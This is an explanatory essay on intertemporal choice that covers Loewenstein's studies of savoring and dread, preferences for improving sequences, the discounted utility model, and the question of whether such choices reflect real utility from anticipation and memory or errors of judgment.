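# Anticipation, dread and the preference for improving sequences: real utility or error?

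## Delaying pleasures, hurrying pains and saving the best for last

An intertemporal choice is a decision whose costs and benefits fall at different times, such as how much to save, when to take a holiday or how soon to see the dentist. Economists and psychologists who study these choices have mostly assumed that people are impatient. On this view, people want good things soon and bad things late, and they give an outcome less weight the further off it is. Much behavior fits this assumption. For example, many people take a smaller sum today over a larger one next year. For decades, the field's main task was to measure how impatient people are.

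Other behavior runs in the opposite direction, and there are three patterns to explain. People delay some pleasures, keeping a bottle of champagne for years or saving up holiday they could have taken. They hurry some pains, asking for the first free appointment once they can no longer avoid the dentist. And they often prefer an improving sequence, a series of outcomes in which the better ones come later, to the same outcomes in the opposite order.

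One natural explanation appeals to the feelings people have before and after an event. Savoring is the pleasure of looking forward to something good, and dread is the distress of waiting for something bad. Both are forms of anticipatory utility, which is pleasure or distress that a person feels now because of an event expected later. Utility from memory is the pleasure or distress of recalling a past event. It is disputed whether such feelings produce the three patterns and whether they would justify them.

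### A kiss, a shock and a hundred hamster cages

The best-known demonstration of the first two patterns is a small survey in Loewenstein's (1987) *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*. Thirty undergraduates stated the most they would pay now for each of five things: getting a kiss from the film star of their choice, avoiding a non-lethal 110-volt electric shock, gaining four dollars, avoiding a loss of four dollars, and avoiding a loss of a thousand dollars. They priced each one as if it would happen immediately and after delays of three hours, one day, three days, one year and ten years, assuming every outcome was certain to happen on time. The table gives the average price as a fraction of the price for the immediate version.

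| Outcome | 3 hours | 24 hours | 3 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the kiss | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.78 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| Avoid the shock | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| Gain $4 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Avoid losing $4 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Avoid losing $1,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The students would pay most for a kiss three days away, 78% more than for an immediate one. They would also pay more for a kiss a year away than for one now, but less for one ten years away. They would pay most to avoid a shock ten years away, 84% more than to avoid an immediate one. A delay of a year raised the amount by 23%, while delays of up to three days hardly changed it. The three sums of money lost value steadily with delay, as economists would expect.

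Loewenstein chose the kiss carefully. Two other reasons for delaying a pleasure hardly apply to it. One is that the delay leaves time to prepare, as fasting improves a dinner, but a person can do little to prepare for a kiss in three days that they couldn't do in one. The other is that the pleasure will be scarcer later, like raspberries in winter, but a film star's kiss is no scarcer in three days than it is today. A kiss is also brief and easy to imagine vividly, so most of the enjoyment may come from waiting for it.

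For the monetary outcomes, he suggested that people who can save and borrow at market interest rates have no reason to let their feelings about time affect the price. This roughly fits the thousand-dollar loss, whose decline in value over the first year corresponds to an interest rate of about 10%. It cannot fully explain the four-dollar gain, which lost a quarter of its value in three days, a higher rate than any bank charges.

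Thirty students' imaginary prices are weak evidence, and the averages are noisy. The peak for the kiss, 1.78, has a standard error of 0.49, so it is only about one and a half standard errors above 1. The 24-hour figure is a little more reliable (1.59, with a standard error of 0.28). The shock result has more support, since Loewenstein could point to several earlier experiments with real shocks in which people also tended to take the immediate one. Savoring has had less support since then, and according to *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, laboratory studies tend to find substantial dread and little savoring.

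Electric shocks are also remote from ordinary economic life, so Loewenstein tried a chore. He asked undergraduates for the lowest wage they would accept to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages in the psychology department's animal laboratory. They would be paid immediately, whether they did the work in the next seven days, in a week two months away, or in a week a year away. An impatient person should ask for less when the work is later, because the pay is just as prompt and the unpleasantness is more distant. But on average the students asked for 30 dollars to do the job in the coming week and 37 dollars to do it in a year.

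The two averages have standard errors of 3.1 and 3.8 dollars, so the seven-dollar gap would be unimpressive if they came from separate groups. But the same 37 people answered every version, and only 2 of them asked for less for the distant week than for the near one. Some of the extra seven dollars may be compensation for committing an afternoon so far ahead, before people have made their plans. Even so, these answers show no sign of the discount that impatience implies.

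### Two dinners

Saving the best for last, the third pattern, requires at least two outcomes. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates three questions and told them to ignore any existing plans. First, 86% preferred a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant to one at a local Greek restaurant. Those 82 students then chose whether to have the French dinner on a Friday one month or two months away, and 80% chose the earlier date. But when they chose the order of two dinners, one on each Friday, 57% put the Greek dinner before the French one.

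The share who wanted to wait for the French meal rose from 20% to 57% when a Greek meal came with it. Economists call choosing to wait in such cases negative time preference, because people choose as if later outcomes had more weight than earlier ones. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews similar findings, including one in which most people preferred a rising wage to a falling one with the same total. In another, Gretchen Chapman described headaches that either faded or worsened, with total pain held equal, over periods from an hour to twenty years. Between 82% and 92% of respondents chose the fading headache, whatever the period.

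### The model these choices contradict

The standard theory of intertemporal choice is the discounted utility model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in a five-page article in 1937. It values a series as the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted less the later it comes:

U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + u(c₃)/(1 + ρ)³ + …

Here c₀ is what the person consumes now, c₁ is what they consume one period later, and so on. The function u converts consumption into utility, commonly read as the person's well-being in that period. The discount rate ρ determines how fast the weights shrink. With ρ at 10% a month, a dinner worth 10 units of utility tonight counts for 10/1.1, or about 9.1, if it is a month away. A shock worth −10 tonight counts for about −9.1 if it comes next month, so the model implies that people should put pains off.

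The two most important assumptions are impatience and separability. Impatience means that ρ is greater than zero, so earlier periods weigh more. Separability means that an outcome adds the same value to a series whatever the other outcomes are. It is built into the formula, which gives each outcome its own term and adds the terms up.

Together they determine how to arrange any fixed set of events. If the French dinner is worth 10 and the Greek dinner 6, with a month between them and ρ still at 10% a month, French first gives 10 + 6/1.1, or 15.45, while Greek first gives 6 + 10/1.1, or 15.09. The ranking doesn't depend on these numbers. Whenever a worse event comes before a better one, swapping them raises the total, because the larger utility gets the heavier weight. Repeating the swap until no such pair is left puts the best event first and the worst last. Loewenstein and Prelec (1991),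 in *Negative Time Preference*, state this as the model's general rule for sequencing. Their later paper points out how odd it is, since someone who followed it everywhere would want their standard of living and health to decline over the years, as long as the lifetime totals stayed the same.

Separability is a stranger assumption than impatience. It implies, in Frederick and colleagues' example, that a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether they ate Italian last night or expect to tomorrow. It also makes the pattern of a life irrelevant, so a steady run of moderate days and a run of alternating highs and lows count as equally good if their discounted totals match.

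Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum, and disclaimed any connection between his formula and welfare. In 1952 he remarked that the wine a person drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow can be expected to affect how they trade wine against milk today. Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the model from a set of axioms in 1960, was similarly cautious. According to Frederick and colleagues, the model won out because it was simple and looked like the familiar formula for compound interest, even though nobody had shown that it described what people do.

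### Why different weights do not help

One might defend the model by changing its weights. The arithmetic allows ρ to be negative, and the model would then predict that people save the best for last.

The survey results conflict with this repair. Bushong (2025) points out in *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that under the model, the price of a delayed outcome divided by the price of the immediate one should equal the discount weight for that delay. Each row of the table above should therefore give the same weights, but the one-year weight would have to be 0.46 for the four-dollar gain and 1.31 for the kiss. A defender could still allow separate weights for kisses, shocks and cash, but "time preference" would then no longer be a single thing.

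The restaurant study rules out even that explanation, because the good at issue is the same dinner throughout. Let w₁ and w₂ be any positive weights on the Friday in one month and the Friday in two months. Let F, G and H be the utilities of the French dinner, the Greek dinner and an ordinary dinner at home, which the person presumably eats on the other Friday when the French dinner is the only restaurant meal.

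- Wanting the lone French dinner sooner means that w₁F + w₂H is greater than w₁H + w₂F. Rearranged, (w₁ − w₂)(F − H) is greater than zero. Since F is greater than H, w₁ must be greater than w₂.
- Wanting the Greek dinner first and the French second means that w₁G + w₂F is greater than w₁F + w₂G. Rearranged, (w₂ − w₁)(F − G) is greater than zero. These students had said that they preferred French, so F is greater than G, and w₂ must be greater than w₁.

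No pair of numbers can fit both majority answers. If 80% of a group gave the first answer and 57% gave the second, at least 37% gave both, so the conflict can't be explained by the two majorities being made up of different students, one impatient and the other patient.

Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. This result is harder for the model to explain, because most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so mentioning it adds nothing to the options. It only reminds people that they are choosing between sequences, and that reminder was enough to shift their answers toward the improving one.

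Loewenstein also tested separability in a way that doesn't depend on impatience. He gave 37 Yale undergraduates a calendar of three weekends and asked whether they would rather have a fancy French dinner on the first or the second, eating at home on the others. Of the students, 84% chose the second. He then asked again, but with a fancy lobster dinner on the third weekend whichever they chose. This time a slight majority chose the first weekend for the French dinner (57% in the original paper, 54% in the later ones). The lobster dinner adds the same value to both options, so if preferences were separable, nobody should switch. Using the lower figure, at least 38% of the students switched. Having the French dinner on the first weekend spreads the two treats out instead of putting them on consecutive weekends.

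The switch is defensible. Only one outcome of a gamble will happen, so when choosing between gambles it makes some sense to ignore whatever they have in common. But in a sequence, all the outcomes happen to the same person, who will be looking forward to the lobster while eating the French dinner or sitting at home. So, as Loewenstein argued, there is no reason to expect the value of one meal to be independent of the other's.

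### What people choose and what they feel

All of these results show what people choose, or say they would choose, but not how anyone felt in the three days before a kiss or the year before a cage-cleaning. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish the two in *Back to Bentham?*. Decision utility is the value that a person's choices imply, and experienced utility is how good or bad the person's moments feel as they are lived. In their example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either one indifferently. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility but different experienced utility.

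The gap matters to anyone trying to infer people's interests from their behavior. It matters equally for a value learner, a system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or reports and acts on the result. If such a system had only the patient's choices as data, it would have no grounds for throwing out the faulty toaster. The student who would pay extra to escape a distant shock is a harder case, because the extra payment could reflect ten years of real distress, a bad forecast, or something other than feeling.

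There are four competing views of that payment, the delayed kiss and the postponed French dinner. The first is that people who make such choices are mistaken about how life will feel, because they misjudge the wait or judge a whole episode by a few of its moments. The second is that they are correctly counting savoring, dread and memory as real pleasures and pains. Loewenstein's formal model fits this view, since it adds utility from anticipation to the discounted sum. The third is that people care about the order of events for its own sake, and may reasonably prefer a life or a month that gets better even if its moments feel no better in total. The fourth is that the preference is largely a product of the elicitation method, meaning the way people are asked for their preference, such as by choosing, pricing or allocating. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein,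 2008) supports this view, since it found no general preference for improvement when people set prices or spread events over the years themselves.

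## The case that anticipation and memory are real utility

People who defend delaying a kiss or hurrying a dental appointment as rational argue that an event's value includes all the feeling it causes, including the feeling before and after it. If someone looks forward to a dinner for a week and remembers it fondly for a month, the dinner's value includes the pleasure of anticipating and remembering it, whereas the discounted utility model counts only the pleasure of the evening itself.

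This claim is older than the model. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, counted the pleasures and pains of anticipation as part of utility in 1789. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1866 that every expected pleasure or pain "affects us with similar feelings in the present time", though the feelings are weaker when it is more uncertain or remote. He later named three causes of pleasure and pain: memory of past events, sensation of present ones and anticipation of future ones. According to Loewenstein, Jevons thought anticipation mattered most for economics, because people who stock up on goods for future use are largely seeking what he called "anticipal pleasure".

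In *The theory of political economy*, Jevons also quotes Bentham's list of what makes a pleasure or pain greater or smaller for one person: its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (nearness in time). Later economists accounted for everything on that list but left out the feelings people have while waiting for the pleasure or pain.

Some economists denied that people feel the future in advance. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in *The Positive Theory of Capital* that people cannot feel future sensations but can picture them, which is how feelings that do not yet exist can move them to act. As Wakker (1996) summarizes the dispute in *Time Preference*, Jevons held that future consumption gives utility now, while Böhm-Bawerk held that it gives only present knowledge of a future utility. If Böhm-Bawerk is right, knowing on Wednesday that Saturday's dinner will be good adds no utility to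 Wednesday, but if Jevons is right, it does, and a model that ignores it undercounts the person's total utility.

Loewenstein's 1987 model included a separate term for the wait, and in 1992 he and Jon Elster wrote a chapter on utility from both memory and anticipation for their collection *Choice over Time*. In their account, an event such as a concert or a minor operation affects a person as they imagine it beforehand, as it happens, and as they remember it. In his review of the book, Wakker suggested studying how worry about future pain leads people to act better, which would make dread useful as well as unpleasant.

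Knight and Gunatilaka's *Memory and anticipation* tested Bentham and Jevons's theory against the modern one, using survey data from China. It added past income and expected future income to a statistical model of subjective well-being, and the results favored the older theory. But cheerful people may expect to earn more, so the link between expected income and well-being does not prove that looking forward to money makes people happier.

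### Loewenstein's model

Loewenstein models a single event that is certain to happen. It starts T days from now, lasts L days, and gives U units of utility a day while it lasts (U is negative for a pain). The model needs three more numbers:

- α (alpha) is the vividness of the event, meaning how easily the person can picture it and feel something about it.
- δ (delta) is the rate at which anticipation weakens with distance. It measures a person's preoccupation with the future, but on an inverted scale, so someone with a low δ savors or dreads even remote events.
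- r is the ordinary discount rate, which gives less weight to all later feelings, including those of anticipation. Loewenstein takes r to be positive and δ to be larger than r, because most people save for retirement long before they start to savor it.

At any moment t during the wait, anticipation is proportional to the utility still to come from the event, with each part of the event weighted less the further off it is:

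A(t) = α × ∫ U e^(−δ(s − t)) ds, for s from T to T + L

Working out the integral gives:

A(t) = (α/δ) × U × (1 − e^(−δL)) × e^(−δ(T − t))

The utility of anticipating a pleasure is larger when the event is better or longer, and it rises faster and faster as the event approaches. Loewenstein took these properties from Jevons, who wrote that the pleasure of expecting a holiday grows slowly at first and then quickly, until it "culminates on the eve of departure".

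The next step is to add up the anticipation over the whole wait. Multiplying A(t) by e^(−rt) and integrating from today to day T gives:

Anticipation = α/(δ(δ − r)) × U × (1 − e^(−δL)) × (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT))

The value of savoring is zero when there is no wait. It grows as the wait lengthens but eventually shrinks, because with a very long wait most of the savoring is far in the future.

The last step is to add the event itself, discounted in the ordinary way:

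Event = (1/r) × U × (1 − e^(−rL)) × e^(−rT)

The event's total value today is the sum of these two amounts. Delay always lowers the second, so a person gains by delaying a pleasure only if the first rises faster than the second falls. Starting from no delay at all, that happens when:

(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

The left side is the savoring that a first moment of delay adds, and the right side is the value lost to discounting in that moment, both per unit of U. For a very brief event, the condition reduces to α > r. This is because 1 − e^(−x) is almost equal to x when x is small, so the left side becomes αL and the right side rL. A person should therefore delay a kiss if its vividness exceeds their discount rate. Their δ affects how long they should wait, but not whether they should wait.

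### A pleasure three days away

Suppose that, per day, r is 0.01, δ is 0.5 and α is 0.05. These numbers are only an illustration. Let the event be very brief and worth 100 units if it happens at once. Just before it, the person enjoys anticipation at a rate of 5 units a day. A day earlier the rate is 3.0, and a week earlier it is only 0.15. Since α is greater than r, some delay is worthwhile. The value of the event after a wait of T days is:

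100 × [e^(−0.01T) + (0.05/0.49) × (e^(−0.01T) − e^(−0.5T))]

| Days until the event | Anticipation | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 99.0 | 102.9 |
| 3.13 | 7.8 | 96.9 | 104.7 |
| 7 | 9.2 | 93.2 | 102.4 |
| 9.6 | 9.2 | 90.8 | 100.0 |
| 14 | 8.9 | 86.9 | 95.8 |
| 28 | 7.7 | 75.6 | 83.3 |

The best delay is about 3.1 days, which makes the pleasure worth about 5% more than having it immediately. Waiting longer adds little savoring, because the person feels so little a week ahead, and the event keeps losing 1% of its value a day. Someone more preoccupied with the future should wait longer. With δ at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the best delay is about 14 days and the gain is about 22%.

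The longer a pleasure lasts, the less reason there is to delay it. With the original numbers, a person should immediately start any pleasure that lasts more than about ten and a half days, so Jevons's holidaymaker should not put off a fortnight away. Delaying a long event postpones all of it, but the pleasure of anticipation comes mostly from its first few days. Loewenstein concludes that people will mainly delay pleasures that are brief and easy to imagine.

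A gain of 5% is small compared with the 78% premium that his students put on a kiss three days away. To produce that premium, α would have to be at least 0.26, which means that a day of looking forward to the kiss would be about a quarter as good as the kiss itself. That is possible when the kiss is from a film star, but it is a strong claim about how pleasant waiting is.

The person in the example is impatient throughout, since r is positive. Loewenstein therefore distinguishes discounting, the preference for having utility sooner, from devaluing, the fall in an outcome's value as it moves further away. An economist who ignored savoring would infer a discount rate of about minus 1.5% a day from the three-day row and about plus 0.65% from the 28-day row, when the true rate is plus 1%. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* draws a similar distinction with the case of Annie, who would rather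 eat a kangaroo steak in the future than have eaten one in the past, but only because she thinks the future steak is bigger and juicier, so she has no real preference about time. Similarly, someone who waits for the kiss may want the extra savoring rather than the delay itself.

### Why dental patients change their minds

For a pain, all the signs in the table reverse. An immediate pain has a disutility of 100 units. With dread included, the total is 104.7 for a pain in three days and 83.3 for one in four weeks. Delay is worse than having the pain now unless it lasts more than about 9.6 days, so a person should put the pain off only if they can do so for longer than that.

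Loewenstein uses this to explain why people who have been avoiding the dentist typically ask for the first free slot when a reminder card arrives. The card rules out the distant dates, and every date that remains is worse than today, so their preferences about dental care and time need not have changed. The model also implies that people will always put off harms with lasting effects, such as the loss of a leg.

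In an experiment Loewenstein cites, even rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one. Rats' heart rate and blood pressure typically rise while they wait for a shock, which suggests that they choose the immediate one out of fear. Studies that measure dread in people test this more directly.

The model treats dread as savoring with the sign reversed, which fits the survey of kisses and shocks badly. A person's δ and r should be the same for both events, so only vividness can differ. At three days, the students' average price had risen sharply for the kiss but hardly at all for avoiding the shock, so the kiss must be more vivid. But at ten years, the price of avoiding the shock had risen and the price of the kiss had fallen, which implies the opposite. Nobody with a single δ and a single r could give both sets of answers, though an average over 30 different students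 might.

### Vividness, saving and sequences

Vividness is hard to observe, but Loewenstein points out that people often try to increase it. Several school districts sent student drivers down a ramp in a wheeled chair that stopped abruptly from five miles an hour. The students learned few new facts about collisions, but the ride made a crash easier to imagine. A television advertisement for a retirement plan showed a young couple declining to join and then aging as they sank into poverty.

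He also uses anticipation to explain why many retired people keep saving, although standard theory says they should spend what they have. Wealth may act as a "licence to savour", because its owner can enjoy imagining what it would buy. Retirement may also make the fear of running out of money more vivid. But retired people may instead save because they don't know how long they will live or because they want to leave something to their children, and saving figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations from his. There is another clue in interviews with family heads, many of whom seemed unable to save for retirement in the abstract but could save for something specific, such as a retirement condominium.

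Under the model, an improving sequence can be worth more than a declining one when the dates are close together. Suppose the French dinner is again worth 10 units and the Greek dinner 6, with one tonight and the other in three days. At the earlier rates, a three-day delay multiplies a dinner's value by 1.047. Eating Greek first gives a total of 6 + 10.47, or 16.47, while eating French first gives 10 + 6.28, or 16.28.

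However, this version still values each event separately, savoring included, and adds up the results, so it is as separable as the discounted utility model. Because each date still has a single weight, it cannot explain why students wanted a French dinner sooner when it was the only one, but put it last when a Greek dinner came with it.

Loewenstein's remedy, in a footnote, is to combine all the feelings a person has at one moment and then apply diminishing returns to the total. This explains why, in the experiment, adding a lobster dinner on the third weekend changed when people wanted a French dinner. The second weekend is already better than the first because the lobster dinner is closer, so the French dinner adds more utility on the first.

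The same remedy cannot explain the students who switched when Loewenstein and Prelec merely mentioned dinner at home. The events were the same, so any theory that counts only the feelings events cause would predict no change.

### Putting it off again

Three days into the wait, the pleasure in the example is again worth 100 now and 104.7 in another 3.1 days, so the person has the same reason to wait again. Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency, because in the usual kind people take their pleasures earlier than they planned. With pains, people change their plans in the opposite direction. Someone who schedules a filling for four weeks away will want to bring it forward once fewer than 9.6 days remain.

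The problem is serious for a theory that counts only feelings. Suppose the person postpones the pleasure every 3.1 days, sincerely believes in each new date, and never has the pleasure. Each round of savoring is worth 7.8 units at its start, and the endless series has a discounted value of about 252, more than twice the value of having the pleasure on its best date. On such a theory, the best policy is to keep postponing the pleasure as long as the person still believes in each new date.

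Loewenstein's main reply is that someone who postpones the bottle from Wednesday to Saturday will find it hard to believe that they will open it on Saturday. Without that belief they cannot savor the prospect, so they have no reason to postpone, and they open the bottle on Wednesday as planned. Breaking the plan could also make it harder to savor other things they are looking forward to.

He adds that many plans have built-in safeguards. People make reservations, order things in advance and arrange to meet friends, and they can make side bets that raise the penalty for backing out. But he accepts that these safeguards often fail. Some children hoard their Halloween candy until it goes stale, and some adults say they desperately need a vacation but keep saving up the days.

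The argument from self-credibility works only for people who notice that they keep breaking their plans and stop believing they will follow through. The children with stale candy apparently kept enjoying the prospect of eating it. Under the model, either their hoarding was a good use of candy or something besides feeling matters.

Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, build a commitment mechanism into the theory. They treat each consumer's decision as a bargain between one self who anticipates, one who experiences and one who remembers. The consumer has an incentive to revise the plan because less time is left for savoring as the planning period goes on. The plan stays consistent if the anticipating self gains bargaining power toward the end of that period.

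Cosaert and Potoms then asked whether Spanish households' spending, recorded every quarter for a year, could have come from such consumers. A version of their model with only anticipation and experience was consistent with about two-thirds of the data. In the households that fitted it, the rise in spending toward the end of the year was larger for restaurants, cinema, recreation and long-distance travel, which people plausibly look forward to. A version that also included memory fitted almost all the data, but it was too flexible for that to mean much. Even the stricter result shows only that the spending is compatible with savoring. They note that spending would shift later in exactly the same way if memories of past consumption made people feel worse.

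### Memory and adaptation

Pleasant memories give people a reason to have pleasures early, because that leaves more time to remember them. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2016), in *Memorable Consumption*, use such memories to explain why people spend heavily on things like honeymoons instead of spreading their consumption evenly. In Cosaert and Potoms's model, anticipation alone makes consumption rise over time, memory alone makes it fall, and the two together can produce a U shape. Therefore, counting every feeling an event causes does not by itself favor saving the best for last.

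Memory also affects how people judge what comes next. In *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, Tversky and Griffin distinguish the happiness or unhappiness a past event brings directly from its effect on the standard people use to judge later events. A superb dinner may be pleasant to remember but make the next one disappointing by comparison. Unlike the direct pleasure of remembering, this contrast is a reason to put the best dinner last.

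Minardi and Savochkin (2019) see a problem for economists in much of this work, because its concepts of utility describe how people feel but have no link to what they choose. They trace the idea that memories affect well-being back to Adam Smith in 1759.

Baucells and Bellezza (2016), in *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, combine anticipation, the event and memory in a single model. They also add adaptation, the way a response weakens as its cause continues or repeats. In their example, someone has booked a restaurant that rates 80 on a 100-point scale. As the person pictures the dinner during the wait, their reference point, the level they have come to expect, climbs from 0 toward 80. What they feel depends on the gap between the dinner and the reference point:

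gap at time t = c × e^(−κ(t − t₀))

Here c is the quality of the event, t₀ is when the person starts to anticipate it, and κ is the speed of adaptation. Before and after the event, the model multiplies this gap by a factor that shrinks with distance in time. For memory, the model uses the gap at the end of the event. The event's total utility is the sum of the feeling at every moment.

In this model, looking forward to a dinner uses up some of the pleasure of eating it. If κ is 0.01 a day and the wait lasts 40 days, the gap at the start of the meal is about 54 instead of 80. A long wait also makes the event less surprising and therefore, in the model, less memorable. There is therefore a best length of wait, and when it is zero, a surprise is better than any notice.

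Baucells and Bellezza asked people how far ahead they would like to hear about various pleasant events. People wanted more notice for bigger events: 180 days for a best friend's wedding and 54 for a distant relative's, 7 days for a fancy dinner and 1 for an ice cream. Baucells and Bellezza also cite an experiment in which people who waited a week for a chocolate rated it more highly than people who got it at once or waited two or four weeks. This supports the idea that there is a best length of wait. But if the ratings reflect only the pleasure of eating, the result contradicts the assumption that anticipation can only reduce the pleasure of the event.

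Adaptation also changes the predicted course of anticipation. In Jevons's and Loewenstein's accounts, anticipation only grows as the event approaches. Baucells and Bellezza expect it to be high when people first hear the news, fade as they get used to the idea, and rise again near the day. They asked 282 people to imagine having a ticket for their favorite band's concert in three months. A U-shaped graph best described the excitement of 61%, while 27% chose a rising one.

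They also surveyed 373 people who had signed up for Tough Mudder obstacle races. Of those in the first third of their wait, 88% rated their excitement at 6 or 7 out of 7, compared with 70% in the middle third and 81% in the last. Each person answered only once, so the dip in the middle comes from comparing different people, not from tracking anyone's excitement over time.

The best time for an unpleasant event can now be at once, as late as possible, or somewhere in between, which leaves some time to get used to the idea but not too much. Baucells and Bellezza predict that people will want to get a mild shock over with quickly but will want time before an operation, provided the delay does little harm.

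Adaptation also makes repeated deferral less attractive. Each extra day of waiting uses up some of the pleasure, so the gain from another postponement keeps shrinking, unlike in Loewenstein's model. Eventually even the small inconvenience of rescheduling outweighs it.

Baucells and Bellezza present their theory mainly as a description of feelings. It predicts choices only if people can forecast their total utility and decide on that basis. Anyone who defends delaying the kiss as the correct choice needs the same assumption, because a person who really savors the wait can still choose wrongly by misjudging how much savoring there will be.

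### Anxiety about what may happen

Loewenstein assumes the event is certain, but people often dread things that may never happen. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It leaves out how people feel before they know the outcome. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extend the theory to include those feelings. In their version, utility comes from psychological states, such as anxiety, which can depend on what may happen later as well as on what is happening now.

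If anticipation counts as utility, people can have a good reason to avoid free information. In standard theory, such information never makes a person deciding alone worse off, because they can always ignore it. But suppose a person has a 10% chance of an illness that no treatment would affect. Knowing they had it would cause 20 units of dread, and knowing they did not would cause none, so a test brings 2 units of dread on average. If not knowing causes 3 units, they should take the test. If they can mostly put the matter out of mind, so that not knowing causes only 1 unit, they should refuse it. In *Anticipatory Utility*, a page about his research, Caplin describes related work on a model of the fear of AIDS testing and a policy meant to encourage testing while slowing the spread of the disease.

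Anxiety can also make people's plans inconsistent. Suppose a gamble is worth 2 units more on average than a safe alternative but would cause 3 units of worry over the month before the person has to choose. Today they want to commit to the safe option. After the month, the worry is in the past whatever they choose, so they take the gamble. If they foresee this, they will worry all month anyway. Caplin and Leahy use a portfolio example to show that such feelings might affect asset prices, since an investor who dislikes months of worry will pay less for a risky asset than its returns alone would justify.

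If anticipation counts as utility, false hope has some value too. In a model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, people choose beliefs that balance the pleasure of optimism against the bad decisions it causes. Baucells and Bellezza avoid this result by separating what people picture from what they believe, so someone can enjoy imagining a win without thinking it any more likely.

Caplin recalls that many theorists thought it was against the rules to model forces like fear, because they affect ordinary choices only indirectly. He replied that the same objection would rule out utility and beliefs, which economists model all the time. That is a good defense of including fear in a theory, but it doesn't show that fear caused any particular choice. Someone who chooses to get an electric shock right away may dread the wait, or may dislike leaving things unfinished.

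## The case that these choices are mistakes

Someone who takes the shock right away may also be wrong about how bad the wait would be. People who save the French dinner for last, or choose a job because its pay rises every year, may be wrong about which order would feel better. To call any of these choices a mistake, a critic needs a way to measure how good an episode is for a person without relying on what the person chose or later remembers. Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up how the person feels at every moment.

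### When an episode is worth the sum of its moments

They start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a particular moment. People can report it during an episode, and the scale has a natural zero, where they feel neither good nor bad. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth similarly imagined a machine that continually recorded a person's pleasure as a curve. The area under the curve between two dates gave the person's happiness over that period.

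Kahneman and colleagues work out what someone has to accept for a sum of this kind to be the right measure. There are three main conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total utility.
- Raising the instant utility of any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total utility raises the total for the whole episode.

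Together with a technical assumption of continuity, these conditions hold if and only if the following formula ranks episodes correctly:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t. The function v never falls as u rises, and it gives a neutral moment the value zero. The formula includes v because rating scales can be uneven. For example, a pain that someone rates 8 may be more than twice as bad as one they rate 4. If equal differences in the ratings represent equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and total utility is the area under Edgeworth's curve.

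Whatever v is, the order of the moments makes no difference. The third condition implies separability, so what an hour adds to the total doesn't depend on the other hours. Separability alone would allow early hours to count more than late ones, but the first condition rules this out. Adding a neutral hour before or after an hour of pain must leave the total exactly as bad, so the pain counts the same in either position.

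A headache with pain levels of 6, 4 and 2 in successive hours totals 12 if the steps on the scale are equal, and so does one that worsens from 2 to 4 to 6. On this theory, a person who cares only about how the hours feel should be indifferent between them, but most of Chapman's respondents chose the fading headache.

The formula has no discount rate either. Kahneman and colleagues argue that total utility is not evaluated from any particular date, so it should not matter how far off a moment is. By this standard, impatience needs as much justification as saving the best for last. The students who wanted a single French dinner sooner had no reason to care about the date unless it affected how they would feel.

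### What the ratings have to include

Kahneman and colleagues accept the objection that separability is unreasonable for events, because events affect each other. In their example, the better choice between a strenuous walk and a book for the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They apply separability only to feelings, and they require each moment's rating to include any effect of earlier events or of what the person expects. If the person enjoys the book more because they are tired, the afternoon's ratings are higher.

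The same applies to anticipation and memory. If someone spends part of Wednesday happily thinking about Saturday's dinner, Wednesday's ratings must include that happiness, and it counts as much as any other. The theory therefore doesn't treat savoring as a mistake. Suppose a brief pleasure is worth 100 units if it happens immediately, and Loewenstein's model has α = 0.05 and δ = 0.5. With no discounting, a three-day wait raises its value to about 107.8, and the value approaches 110 as the wait gets longer.

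The first two views of these choices disagree partly about facts. Both accept that a person can have good reason to put the French dinner last if that makes the whole period feel better, but they disagree about whether it does and whether people can tell. People who value order for its own sake object to the theory on different grounds, since they deny that feelings are all that counts. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by applying their theory only where a separate value judgment has already made experience the relevant standard.

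### Judging changes instead of levels

One likely error is to judge a series by its ups and downs. People adapt, so they compare each new outcome with what they are used to. A salary that climbs from $23,000 to $27,000 in steps of $1,000 then looks like four gains, and the same salaries in reverse order look like four losses. People also tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. For example, few people will accept an even bet to win or lose the same amount. If losses count double, the rising salary scores plus 4 and the falling one minus 8, even though the five yearly amounts are the same.

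Loewenstein and Prelec point out that people could come to prefer a rising salary in two ways. They may imagine living on each salary, getting used to it, and then enjoying a raise or suffering a cut, so that their preference rests on a forecast of how they will feel. Or they may just dislike the look of a series that goes down, without imagining any of the years in it.

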